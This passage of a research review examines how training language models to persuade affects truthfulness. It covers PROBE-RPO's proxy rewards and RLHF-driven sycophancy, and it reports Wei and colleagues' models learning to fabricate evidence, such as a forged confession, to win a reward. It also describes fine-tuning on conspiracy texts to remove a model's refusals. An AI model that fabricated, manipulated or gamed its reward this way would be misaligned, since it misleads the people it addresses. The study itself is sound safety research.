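Accuracy fell more for other reasons. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instructions, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which had made it much more persuasive, also reduced its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points.

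The evidence suggests that false claims do not persuade better than true ones, so a system optimised for persuasion need not drift toward them. The researchers told one Llama model to use fabricated information. This raised the share of its claims that were inaccurate by 2.5 percentage points but did not make it significantly more persuasive, and if anything made it slightly less so. When they compared conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive.

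A better explanation is that inaccuracy is a by-product of saying more. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts as it packs more into a conversation, and then use weaker material. The instruction to concentrate on information the listener was unlikely to know may have made this worse, because obscure statistics are presumably easier to get wrong than familiar ones.

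If false claims were what persuaded people, a developer could make a model less persuasive by making it truthful. If they are a by-product, a developer may be able to remove most of them without making the model much less persuasive, which would be good for a health adviser. But a truthful model could then still be very persuasive, so accuracy checks alone would not limit its influence.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, instructions, personalisation and training. They used machine learning to find the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations shifted beliefs by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

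The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations contained 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or roughly seven false or doubtful claims per conversation instead of one. They also contained about three times as many accurate claims, so listeners may well have come away both better informed and more misinformed. A company that tracked only belief shift would see a 6.5-point improvement and miss the false claims.

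### Rewarding each turn of a conversation

Training a model on conversations with other AIs avoids having to collect thousands of conversations with people. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model, rewarding it when an AI listener moved toward its position on a seven-point scale. In three-round conversations, the average shift toward the model's position rose from 0.21 points to 0.38.

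The improvement carried over to listeners the model had not trained with, but the choice of listener affected the size of the shift far more than the training did. The untrained model moved one Llama listener by 0.21 points and a Mistral listener by 1.34. Forty-five people checked whether the Llama listener's changes in position looked reasonable, but nobody tested whether the trained model was better at persuading people. It would be risky to assume that it was, given how much the AI listeners differed.

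*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (October 2026) addresses a weakness of rewarding a model only when a conversation ends. A good question in the second turn gets the same credit as a clumsy remark in the fourth, so the reward doesn't show which messages helped. The paper's method, PROBE-RPO, adds a smaller reward after every turn.

The conversations are more elaborate than a debate over a policy. In one, a hospital's chief medical officer has to convince the head of critical care to give up a sepsis-detection protocol he helped pioneer. The AI playing the head of critical care has a hidden profile in which he distrusts administrators and fears that a change would reopen an inquiry into two past complications. He can accept, accept if he can verify something first, refuse, or remain undecided.

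#### How the reward works

After each of the listener's replies, the system makes a temporary copy of the conversation, in which it asks the listener three yes/no questions: whether the persuader has understood what worries the listener, whether the persuader is using effective strategies, and whether the listener has become more open to the proposal. These questions are the "probes" in the name PROBE-RPO, but "listener questions" is a clearer term because "probe" can also mean a classifier that reads a model's activations.

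The system does not wait for a written answer. It reads the probabilities that the listener model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and then discards the copy, so neither party's later messages are affected. The score for each question is

s = P(yes) − P(no)

which runs from −1 for a certain no to +1 for a certain yes. B is the average of the three scores, and the reward for a turn is half of the change in B:

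reward = (B now − B before) / 2

Suppose the doctor starts with a 5% probability of "yes" and a 95% probability of "no" on all three questions. Each score is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9, so B is −0.9. The medical officer then asks the doctor what he dislikes about the new protocol and listens to the answer. His probability of "yes" rises to 40% for whether she understands his worries, 10% for whether her strategy is effective and 25% for whether he is more open. If the rest goes to "no", the scores are −0.2, −0.8 and −0.5, which average to −0.5. The reward for that turn is (−0.5 − (−0.9)) / 2 = 0.2.

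Rewarding the change in B, rather than its level, gives the persuader no credit for a listener who was already friendly. It also removes any incentive to drag out a conversation. If B goes from −0.9 to −0.5, then to 0.3 and finally to 0.7, the rewards are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. They add up to 0.8, half of the total rise in B. Ten small steps between the same two points would earn the same total.

The scores tend to jump, and more than 80% of them were above 0.95 or below −0.95. In one conversation, a lab manager tried to convince a senior scientist to repeat an experiment before publishing it. The manager's first two turns earned almost nothing. Proposing a 30-day plan with no forms or committees then earned 0.72, and leaving the terms up to the scientist in the next turn earned another 0.24.

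The turn rewards are only part of the total:

total reward = outcome reward + λ × (sum of turn rewards)

The outcome reward includes 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for refusal. An AI judge adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the quality of the persuader's strategy. λ sets the weight of the measured score, as in the penalties used to suppress a trait, but here a higher score raises the reward.

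#### What the training achieved

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, and tested it on 120 new scenarios. With λ = 0.5, it won full acceptance in 52.5% of them. The strongest version trained on outcomes alone, which also had the judge's score, reached 35.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model that had instructions but no special training, reached 25.8%, and Qwen3-4B before training reached 5%.

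Most of the improvement came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision. Refusals were more common than with the outcome-only version, at 9.2% compared with 4.2%. The trained model also persuaded two AI listeners it had not encountered before, winning full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of a smaller set of scenarios and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%. So it had not just learned the weaknesses of one listener, but it could still have learned weaknesses that AI listeners share, such as giving in once someone has addressed every objection on a list.

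The turn rewards seem to help by giving the model something to learn from when outcomes don't vary. The model attempted each scenario four times, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all four received the same outcome reward, that reward couldn't distinguish between them. This happened in 21% of groups with λ = 0. With λ = 0.5 it was about half as common, and in most of those cases the turn rewards still distinguished better attempts from worse ones.

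#### When belief rises but agreement does not

The researchers doubled the weight on the reward for belief change to λ = 1 and left everything else the same. The listener's final belief was as high as before, with B averaging 0.67 in both cases. But full acceptance fell from 52.5% to 30.0%, below the outcome-only version. More conversations ended in conditional acceptance (34.2%, up from 20.8%) or with no decision (28.3%, up from 17.5%).

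This is a small, direct example of a proxy diverging from its goal. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what a developer wants. Here the developer wanted full acceptance, and the proxy was the listener's answers to three questions. The two usually go together, since a listener who feels misunderstood is unlikely to agree to anything, but they diverge near the end of a conversation. With λ = 0.5, the total weighted turn reward averaged 0.479 in conversations that ended in full acceptance and 0.461 in those that ended in conditional acceptance. The outcome reward for the same two endings differs by 2 points. A model that learns too much from the turn rewards therefore gets little extra reward for moving a listener from conditional to full acceptance.

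The persuader's messages show the same conflict. Of the 13 kinds of move labelled, spelling out who would do what and by when was most strongly associated with full acceptance, with an increase of about 16 percentage points. It also had the worst association with the turn reward, probably because logistics do little to make a listener feel understood. Open questions about the listener's concerns had the best association with the turn reward but no significant link to acceptance. Training on belief change therefore pushes the model toward asking questions, which is useful early on but does not secure acceptance.

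The example is unusually clear because the researchers could measure both the proxy and the goal. In ordinary use, a company may be able to measure only the proxy. Choosing λ by the training scores would have led to the worst setting, λ = 1, which had the highest acceptance rate in training and the lowest on new scenarios. Between two later checkpoints of that run, the training rate rose while the rate on new scenarios fell from 25.0% to 17.5%.

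The exact numbers call for some caution because the researchers trained only one model for each value of λ and chose each model's best checkpoint using the same 120 scenarios on which they report results. Selecting checkpoints this way tends to inflate all three scores. When they compared the runs after the same amount of training, the pattern was similar: 21.7% for λ = 0, 52.5% for λ = 0.5 and 25.0% for λ = 1. Full acceptance by an AI listener is also a proxy for persuading a person, which the researchers did not measure.

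In this case, the gap between proxy and goal made the model a weaker persuader. Such a gap is more worrying for developers who want to use a similar score for control. If a model can raise the listener's answers without winning more agreement, another model might be able to lower them while winning just as much agreement. A developer who penalised the score would then see it fall and wrongly conclude that the model had become less persuasive.

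The method could also include a question about whether the listener feels pressured, with its sign reversed so that the model loses reward when pressure rises. The researchers give the formula for this but did not use it in any experiment. Using it would test whether a model can learn to persuade people without pressuring them, at least as far as an AI listener can recognise pressure.

### Whether more optimisation means more persuasion

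Dalmiere and colleagues tested on human readers whether each stage of training makes a model more persuasive. They randomly assigned 835 people in the US to five groups. Everyone read short texts on ten issues, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state and whether the penny should stay in circulation, and rated their agreement before and after each one. One group read neutral texts. The other four read arguments written by GPT-4 or one of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B and personalised to each reader's age, politics and values.

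The three versions came from successive stages of training. The researchers started with a copy of the model that someone had altered to refuse fewer requests, but it still declined to make texts more persuasive. They therefore fine-tuned it on web pages about conspiracy theories, which overcame the remaining refusals and produced the first version. For the second, they fine-tuned it further on arguments from an Anthropic dataset that records how much each argument changed readers' views. For the third, they added preference optimisation, the same general kind of training on preferred and rejected replies that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. Each training pair contained two arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' views considerably more than the other.

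| Text written by | Average attitude change |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Llama after persuasive fine-tuning | 0.178 |
| Llama after preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Persuasive fine-tuning increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest but clear effect. Preference optimisation added almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations). This appears to contradict the assumption that a developer can keep making a model more persuasive by optimising harder.

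This result is weak evidence that preference optimisation doesn't work, though. With about 175 people in each of the two groups, it is compatible with a true effect from roughly −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a useful gain. The preference pairs also came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning. The model had already been trained on those arguments ten times, and the new stage added only information about which of them had worked better. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and they did not register their analysis in advance.

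Other results in the study are puzzling. GPT-4's personalised arguments had no more effect than neutral text, whereas a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The training effects also depended on readers' prior views, but the estimates broken down by those views put the preference-optimised model well behind the fine-tuned one, even for a typical reader. That is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical group averages, which are probably the safer comparison.

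The two studies with human participants also appear to conflict on which methods work. Training the model to copy persuasive examples made no detectable difference in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, but it was the only step with a clear benefit in the study by Dalmiere and colleagues. Training the model on which replies did better helped in the first study but not in the second.

The models' starting points may explain the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues' models could already hold a conversation and argue for a position when asked, so they had little to learn from imitation. Dalmiere and colleagues' model had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, over three passes through its training data. Some of its improvement may have come from relearning how to write an ordinary argument. No group read texts the model wrote before the conspiracy training, so the study can't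 separate this relearning from a gain in persuasive skill.

The two studies also used different data. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model learned from tens of thousands of conversations, each with a measurement of how a real person's view had changed, and it could score new replies. The preference stage in the smaller study could only rank a fixed set of existing arguments. More optimisation on the same data soon stops helping, and PROBE-RPO shows that it can do harm when the score is an imperfect measure of the goal.

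Someone training a persuasive model is therefore likely to gain more from new data on how people respond than from extra rounds of training. University researchers have to pay for each conversation, but a company with a popular chatbot could collect this data from its users.

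## What models learn when only belief change is rewarded

When Hackenburg and colleagues used predicted belief change to choose among finished replies, accuracy fell slightly. Wei and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and Princeton, trained models by reinforcement learning with belief change itself as the reward. After 100 training steps, the models were inventing evidence in most conversations, even though they were instructed to be honest.

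### A trial with a fixed list of evidence

False claims are hard to count when a model can say anything, because someone has to check each one against the outside world. Wei and colleagues made them easier to count by using a courtroom game from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The game is based on records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Cheng and colleagues split each trial's transcript into a list of separate items of evidence, such as a constable's testimony that he found missing clothes under a bed. If a prosecutor in the game mentions a witness or document that isn't on the list for that trial, the prosecutor has made it up.

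In each game, one AI plays the prosecutor and another plays a juror. The prosecutor sees the whole list and chooses what to present over three rounds. After each round, the juror estimates the probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5, while a stubborn one starts at 0.1 and is told to demand strong, corroborated proof. The main prosecutors were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which trained on 1,121 trials, with another 100 kept for testing.

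The reward was

reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score depends only on whether the model has laid out its reasoning and argument properly. If a stubborn juror's belief rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the belief part of the reward is 0.7, whether the prosecutor used real evidence or invented it.

A third AI role, the auditor, checked each conversation for 42 persuasion strategies. The researchers class 31 of these as acceptable, and the other 11 count as manipulative here. Some of the 11 distort the facts by inventing evidence or misreporting real evidence. Others coerce the juror, for example by threatening them, posing as an official, or dictating what probability they should reach.

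The auditor counted a claim as fabricated only if it added something specific and checkable, such as a named person, an object, a date or a quantity. It didn't count unjustified conclusions or doubtful cases, so the totals are probably low. Human annotators reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 conversations and agreed with 95% of the verdicts (a kappa of 0.81). They saw the verdicts first, which may have raised the agreement.

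### What the training produced

Against the stubborn juror, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The largest possible shift is 0.9, so the trained models left the juror about 96% sure of guilt on average. With average certainty that high across 100 different trials, the juror could hardly have been distinguishing strong cases from weak ones.

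Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. By the end of training, nearly every conversation between the smaller model and the stubborn juror contained at least one, compared with 73% of its conversations with the neutral juror. The number of different manipulative strategies per trial rose by more than 25%.

In one test case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained model's first argument relied mostly on listed evidence and raised the juror's estimated probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.45. The juror replied that the case still lacked an eyewitness or a confession. In the next round the model produced a confession, a note in the handwriting of one defendant, David Gutteridge: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also added surveillance footage from a pub, although the case came from the Old Bailey records, which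 end in 1913, and told the juror that the probability of guilt was now over 90%.

The juror had in effect listed what would convince it, and the model made up the missing evidence. A good human prosecutor would also listen for the weak point in a case, but would then have to find real evidence or admit there was none.

Wei and colleagues also tested the same models outside the courtroom, as a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house whose true features were on record, and as a nutritionist advising a patient on energy levels. Although the models had trained only on courtroom trials, they fabricated substantially more in both settings than before training, and the larger model's count of fabrications more than doubled. The effects of fine-tuning had also spread to new topics in Chang and colleagues' experiment, but in Wei and colleagues' experiment they included making up facts.

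This is reward hacking, but the score matched the outcome, unlike in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. The juror did end up wanting to convict, so a developer who compared the score with the outcome would have found nothing wrong. The score was meant to reward persuasion through honest use of the evidence, but its formula had no term for honesty, and the model defeated that purpose.

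### Why fabrication raised the reward

Wei and colleagues then asked which strategies were associated with larger belief shifts. They collected 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror, including some in which the model was told to use only one strategy. Some trials are easier to win than others, so final beliefs are not directly comparable. A final belief of 0.5 is a poor result when police found the stolen goods in the defendant's room, but a good one when the only witness is unreliable. The researchers therefore removed the average effects of each trial, model and type of instruction before calculating the correlations.

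Misreporting evidence, inventing evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger shifts in belief. Some acceptable strategies were too, including logical appeal and anchoring, which sets an initial reference point for the listener. Honest persuasion could therefore earn a high reward, but the formula did not favor it, and training strengthened whatever raised the score most easily. The associations may not be causal, because a model may use a strategy in the same conversations where it argues more forcefully in other ways.

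The juror's instructions made fabrication unusually effective. They said the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it did reveal was "always true". A juror who accepts this has no reason to doubt a surprise confession.

Some invented figures show how much depends on that assumption. Suppose 20% of guilty defendants and 0.2% of innocent ones have written a confession. A confession is then 100 times as likely if the defendant is guilty, so a juror who puts the probability of guilt at 0.45 should raise it to 0.99 on seeing one. Now suppose the juror knows that the prosecutor makes up a confession in half of the cases that lack one. The prosecutor will produce a confession in 60% of guilty cases (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) and 50.1% of innocent ones (0.002 + 0.998 × 0.5). A confession is now only 1.2 times as likely if the defendant is guilty, so the juror should raise the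 probability to just 0.49.

The fixed list probably made fabrication more likely. A model arguing about road charges can look for another true fact, but a prosecutor who has used every item on a short list can say something new only by inventing it. The rate of six fabrications per trial is therefore not a reliable estimate for open conversation, although the incentive to fabricate would be similar.

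### Lying, or failing to notice

Wei and colleagues call a fabrication deception if the model recognises that the claim has no support and makes it anyway, and hallucination if the model fails to recognise this. Better fact-checking by the model would help only with hallucination.

To tell them apart, the researchers took 100 fabricated claims from each model before training, halfway through and at the end. They then showed the claims to earlier and later versions of the same model and asked whether each claim about the case was true. In one test, the model saw the evidence list and answered as an outsider. In the other, the researchers returned it to the trial just before the round in which the claim had appeared, and the judge interrupted with a question it had to answer truthfully.

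Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, so the fabrications had become more blatant. But later versions of the model were worse at recognising the same claims as false. Both models also made more mistakes as prosecutors than as outsiders. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication is hallucination and that the pressure of the role makes it worse.

The courtroom version of the test is hard to interpret because a prosecutor that vouches for a false claim might be mistaken or might be keeping up a lie. The outsider version is easier to interpret, but it tests what a model can recognise when asked, which may differ from what it computed while writing the argument. Probing the model's activations during the argument might help, as it did for Bottman and Oblomkov on logic problems.

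In one conversation, the model seems more confused than cunning. In an assault case from 1849, it listed the strategies it was forbidden to use, promised to make no false claims, and then invented a letter as proof that the defendant had threatened the victim, but the wording it quoted was a threat from the victim's side against the defendant. It also dated the letter 1 November and said this was a week before the assault, which took place on 3 November.

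### Remedies

#### Instructions and good examples

The simplest remedy was to define all 42 strategies in the prompt and forbid the 11 manipulative ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced manipulative strategies per trial by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on 614 conversations in which the auditor had found no manipulation. Conversations the models had written themselves reduced manipulative strategies by 19.2% for the smaller model and 27.2% for the larger one. Conversations written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, reduced them by 45.1% and 16.4%.

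Most of the benefit of learning from examples wore off once the models were rewarded for belief change alone, because that reward favours fabrication. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still manipulated less than the others at the same stage, but they too were becoming more manipulative.

#### A penalty for manipulation

The researchers next changed the reward itself:

new reward = old reward − 0.3 × number of manipulative strategies used

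This works like the trait penalties described earlier, except that an auditor reads the text and scores it. These are the results after 200 training steps.

| Model and starting point, with the penalty | Manipulative strategies per trial | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, instructions only | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Larger model, instructions only | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Smaller model, instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −72.1% | +31.0% |
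| Larger model, instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The penalised models became more persuasive, but they gained much less than under the original reward, which raised belief shift by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. The best combination balanced persuasion and restraint at a level comparable to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, both far stronger models. Similar patterns appeared with a 14-billion-parameter prosecutor and with a juror from another developer, DeepSeek.

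In the case of the sailor's clothes, a penalised model argued from the listed evidence and still brought the juror to 0.82 by the second round, for a reward of 0.82 − 0.1 = 0.72. If an invented confession had brought the juror to 0.96, the reward would have been 0.96 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.56, which is lower than the reward for the honest argument.

In a weak case, the invented confession earns more than honesty. If the real evidence could move the juror only from 0.1 to 0.3, honesty would earn 0.2 and the invented confession would still earn 0.56. A fixed penalty therefore protects defendants least when there is little evidence against them, which is when they are most likely to be innocent.

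The penalty also counts each strategy only once per conversation, so the first invented fact lowers the model's reward by 0.3 and later ones don't lower it further. This may be one reason the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. Deducting 0.3 for every fabricated claim would fix this, since three such claims would cancel the largest possible belief shift, but any mistake by the auditor would then lower the model's reward by more.

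The auditor both supplied the penalty and measured the improvement, so the models may have learned to manipulate in ways it does not detect. The human check offers some reassurance because it included conversations from penalised models, but it covered only 30 conversations in all.

#### Teaching a model to recognise fabrication

If models fabricate partly because they fail to notice their fabrications, teaching them to notice might help. Wei and colleagues added a second training task in which the model judged statements about a case as true or false. Some false statements were real items with one detail changed, so the model couldn't succeed just by learning that fabrications tend to be short.

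The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but in the trials they used about as many manipulative strategies as models without the extra training. The penalty reduced manipulation without making the models much better at spotting it. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that recognises falsehoods in a test will avoid them when using them earns more reward. The results also suggest that ignorance was not the main reason the models manipulated, at least by the end of training.

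### Sales, elections and social media

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a weaker version of the same problem in settings closer to business. The title refers to achieving competitive success by sacrificing good behaviour. They trained two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different life stories, who each chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave.

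Misconduct rose in most of the comparisons even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. A trained Llama model's sales pitches did about 6 percentage points better than an even split against the original model's, while the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. In one pitch for a watch case, the model added that the material was soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A trained Qwen model's social media posts did 7.5 points better than an even split, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%.

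El and Zou report the second change as a 188.6% increase, which is correct but easy to misread, because more than 95% of the posts still contained no detected disinformation. But disinformation in the Llama model's posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training. When the researchers replaced the life stories with demographic profiles, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation still rose on average, but election disinformation did not.

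These changes are small compared with the jump from one fabrication to six in the courtroom. El and Zou's models trained on preferred examples in a single pass, while Wei and colleagues' models kept producing new arguments and adjusting to the score, which gave them more chances to find arguments that scored well. The simulated customers also were not told to treat every statement as true. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell how much each factor contributed.

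El and Zou did test one result on people. Shown pairs of product descriptions, participants picked the one from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the gain in the simulation. So training on simulated customers can produce text that real ones prefer. But participants judged only which description would make someone more likely to buy. A shopper who later finds that the case isn't silicone might return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou suggest that real users could penalise fabrication.

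### Whether people would reward the same tactics

A model trained to persuade simulated listeners can learn tactics that wouldn't work on people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, each containing one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. They asked eight AI models to play the poster and say whether each reply would change the poster's view. The models' answers barely agreed with the posters' actual reactions (kappas between 0.079 and 0.178).

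The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. They also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while people responded better to new material. A persuader trained to persuade such models might overuse invented experts and official documents, roughly as the courtroom models did.

The models agreed with one another much more than with people. Testing a persuader on a second AI juror, as Wei and colleagues did with DeepSeek's model, is therefore less reassuring, because the two jurors may share the same weaknesses. Some simulated listeners are also too easy to persuade, a problem named in the title of a 2026 paper by Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues, *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), one persuasion method succeeded at least 89% of the time on three existing benchmarks,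 but only 37% on a new one whose simulated listeners drew on more realistic experiences. The benchmarks also set different tasks, so the listeners may not account for the whole gap.

Cheng and colleagues try to make simulated jurors more varied by giving them explicit rules for changing their minds. A cautious juror, for example, might follow

new belief = χ × starting belief + (1 − χ) × belief justified by the evidence

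where χ (chi) runs from 0 to 1. With χ = 0.5, a juror who starts at 0.1 and sees evidence that justifies 0.9 moves only to 0.5. Small persuaders that trained with a mix of such jurors achieved 2.5–12% more belief change than those that trained only with jurors who weighed evidence by the standard rules of probability. Better simulations would make safety tests more realistic, and they would also make better training partners for a persuader.

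We can't assume that people would notice the fabrications. Surveillance footage in a Victorian courtroom would be obviously false, but listeners in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* were poor at noticing ordinary false claims. Still, false claims were not especially persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests the same. About half of the conversations contained false statements, whether the persuader was an AI or a human, but in one analysis flattery was the only tactic that predicted success.

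A model trained on real people might therefore fabricate less and flatter more than the courtroom models. This is a guess, because nobody appears to have run the courtroom training with human jurors.

### Measuring the method as well as the result

Developers should record how a model persuades as well as how much. If models were ranked only by belief shift, the model that forged a confession would place above the penalised model that argued from the constable's testimony. Counting fabricated claims would reverse that ranking. The reward also has to include this count, because the effect of instructions and examples alone faded.

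The count requires a list to check against. A company could give an auditor the same kind of list that Wei and colleagues used, such as a shop's product catalogue or a clinic's treatment guidelines. No such list exists for arguments about immigration or the existence of God, so an auditor would need to judge evidence from the whole of public debate.

The definition of manipulation also determines which tactics a penalty misses. The 31 strategies that the courtroom study treats as acceptable include appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure, and small cues that influence people without their noticing. El-Sayed and colleagues would class some uses of these as manipulation. A model that loses reward for inventing evidence but not for frightening people may learn to frighten them more.

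Leaving out evidence carries no penalty either, because the game lets the prosecutor choose what to reveal. This is normal in a trial where the defence can answer. A health assistant that listed every benefit of a drug and none of its side effects would also pass a check for fabricated claims, but the patient would have nobody to argue the other side.

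## How rewarding approval and agreement can produce persuasion

Few companies need a chatbot that can win convictions, but they all want people to like its replies, and many train it on people's ratings. People tend to rate a reply more highly when they agree with it. The model can reach agreement by adopting the user's view, which is sycophancy if it gives up accuracy, or by bringing the user to its own view, which is persuasion.

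Suppose a user with a cold is sure that antibiotics will cure it. The model and the user will end up agreeing if the model gives in, if it convinces the user that antibiotics don't work on colds, or if it talks the user into a different mistake, such as believing that raw garlic cures a cold overnight. A reward that depends only on agreement is the same in all three cases.

Agreeing with the user is usually easier than persuading them, because the model controls what it writes but not what the user believes. But agreeing can also persuade, by strengthening what the user already believes. If someone suspects a colleague of plotting against them, a model that takes their side may leave them more certain.

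### How training changes the mix of replies

The usual way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. Developers normally also penalise the chatbot for drifting far from the original model. If training finds the best balance between the reward and this penalty, the result for any one prompt is

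new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to divide each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to 100%. The number β (beta) sets how close the trained model stays to the original. The calculation below is for the user with a cold, using invented rewards and β = 0.2.

| Reply | Old share | Reward | Old share × exp(reward / 0.2) | New share |
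|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that antibiotics don't cure colds | 60% | 0.5 | 0.6 × 12.2 = 7.3 | 25% |
| Agrees that antibiotics will cure the cold | 30% | 0.8 | 0.3 × 54.6 = 16.4 | 56% |
| Argues the user into the garlic cure | 10% | 0.8 | 0.1 × 54.6 = 5.5 | 19% |

The accurate reply falls from 60% to 25%. Both false replies grow by the same factor, about 1.9, because they earn the same reward, so giving in stays three times as common as arguing for garlic. If the original model had argued for garlic 30% of the time and given in 10% of the time, arguing would end up three times as common as giving in. The reward makes the accurate reply less common, but the original model's mix of replies determines whether sycophancy or persuasion dominates.

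The accurate reply's share also depends on the strength of training. The share would be 53% with β = 1 and below 1% with β = 0.05.

According to the formula, a reply that the original model never writes will never appear, but a rare one can become common if the developer repeats the process. Suppose a manipulative reply makes up 1% of the original model's replies and receives a reward of 0.8, while every other reply receives 0.5. One round with β = 0.2 raises its share to 4%. If each further round starts from the newly trained model, the share rises to 17%, then 48%, then 80%.

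### When ratings favour agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (February 2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used this formula to work out when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. (They write it as exp(β × reward), so a large β means strong training in their paper but weak training here.) They define a model's sycophancy as how often it endorses the user's view on prompts where that view is false. The user may state the view outright or imply it with a loaded question.

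For a single prompt, the calculation needs only two groups of replies, those that endorse the false view and those that don't. Let p be the original share that endorse it, E₁ the average of exp(reward / β) among those replies, E₀ the average among the rest, and Z the average over all replies. Then

change in sycophancy = p × (1 − p) × (E₁ − E₀) / Z

In the example, p is 0.3, E₁ is 54.6, E₀ is 18.2 and Z is 29.1, so the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 36.4 / 29.1 = 0.26. Sycophancy therefore rises from 30% to 56%, as in the table. A model that almost never endorsed the mistake would change much less in one round, because p × (1 − p) would be close to zero.

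When training is weak, sycophancy rises if replies that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than other replies. Stronger training gives more weight to the highest-scoring replies, so a few very flattering replies with exceptional scores could increase sycophancy even if corrections scored better on average.

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to the raters who compare replies. Only comparisons between a reply that endorses the mistake and one that corrects it can create the difference. For each such pair, they take the share q of raters who prefer the endorsing reply, calculate ln(q / (1 − q)), and average the results. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, a positive average means it will favour agreement.

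Raters who mildly prefer agreement in most pairs but strongly reject it in the worst cases could produce a reward that favours correction on average. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the endorsing reply in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, perhaps because that reply is dangerous. In log-odds, the nine pairs contribute 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.6, so the average is slightly negative.

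The researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistake or an objection such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

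They then had a model write several replies to each prompt without telling it which side to take, and kept the reply with the highest reward. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the main prediction, although the formula assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks.

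#### A penalty that covers one route

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a penalty from any reply that endorses a false view:

penalty = β × ln(E₁ / E₀)

If E₁ is no larger than E₀, no penalty is needed. In the example, the penalty is 0.2 × ln(54.6 / 18.2) = 0.22, which lowers the reward for endorsing antibiotics from 0.8 to 0.58. Sycophancy then stays at 30%, as intended. The accurate reply rises from 25% to 40%, but the garlic argument also rises, from 19% to 30%, because it contradicts the user and so is not penalized.

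This is only a worked example, and Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. But it shows how training could improve a measure of sycophancy while making false persuasion more common. The penalties on a sycophancy direction described earlier could have the same weakness if they don't apply to other false replies.

#### What real ratings reward

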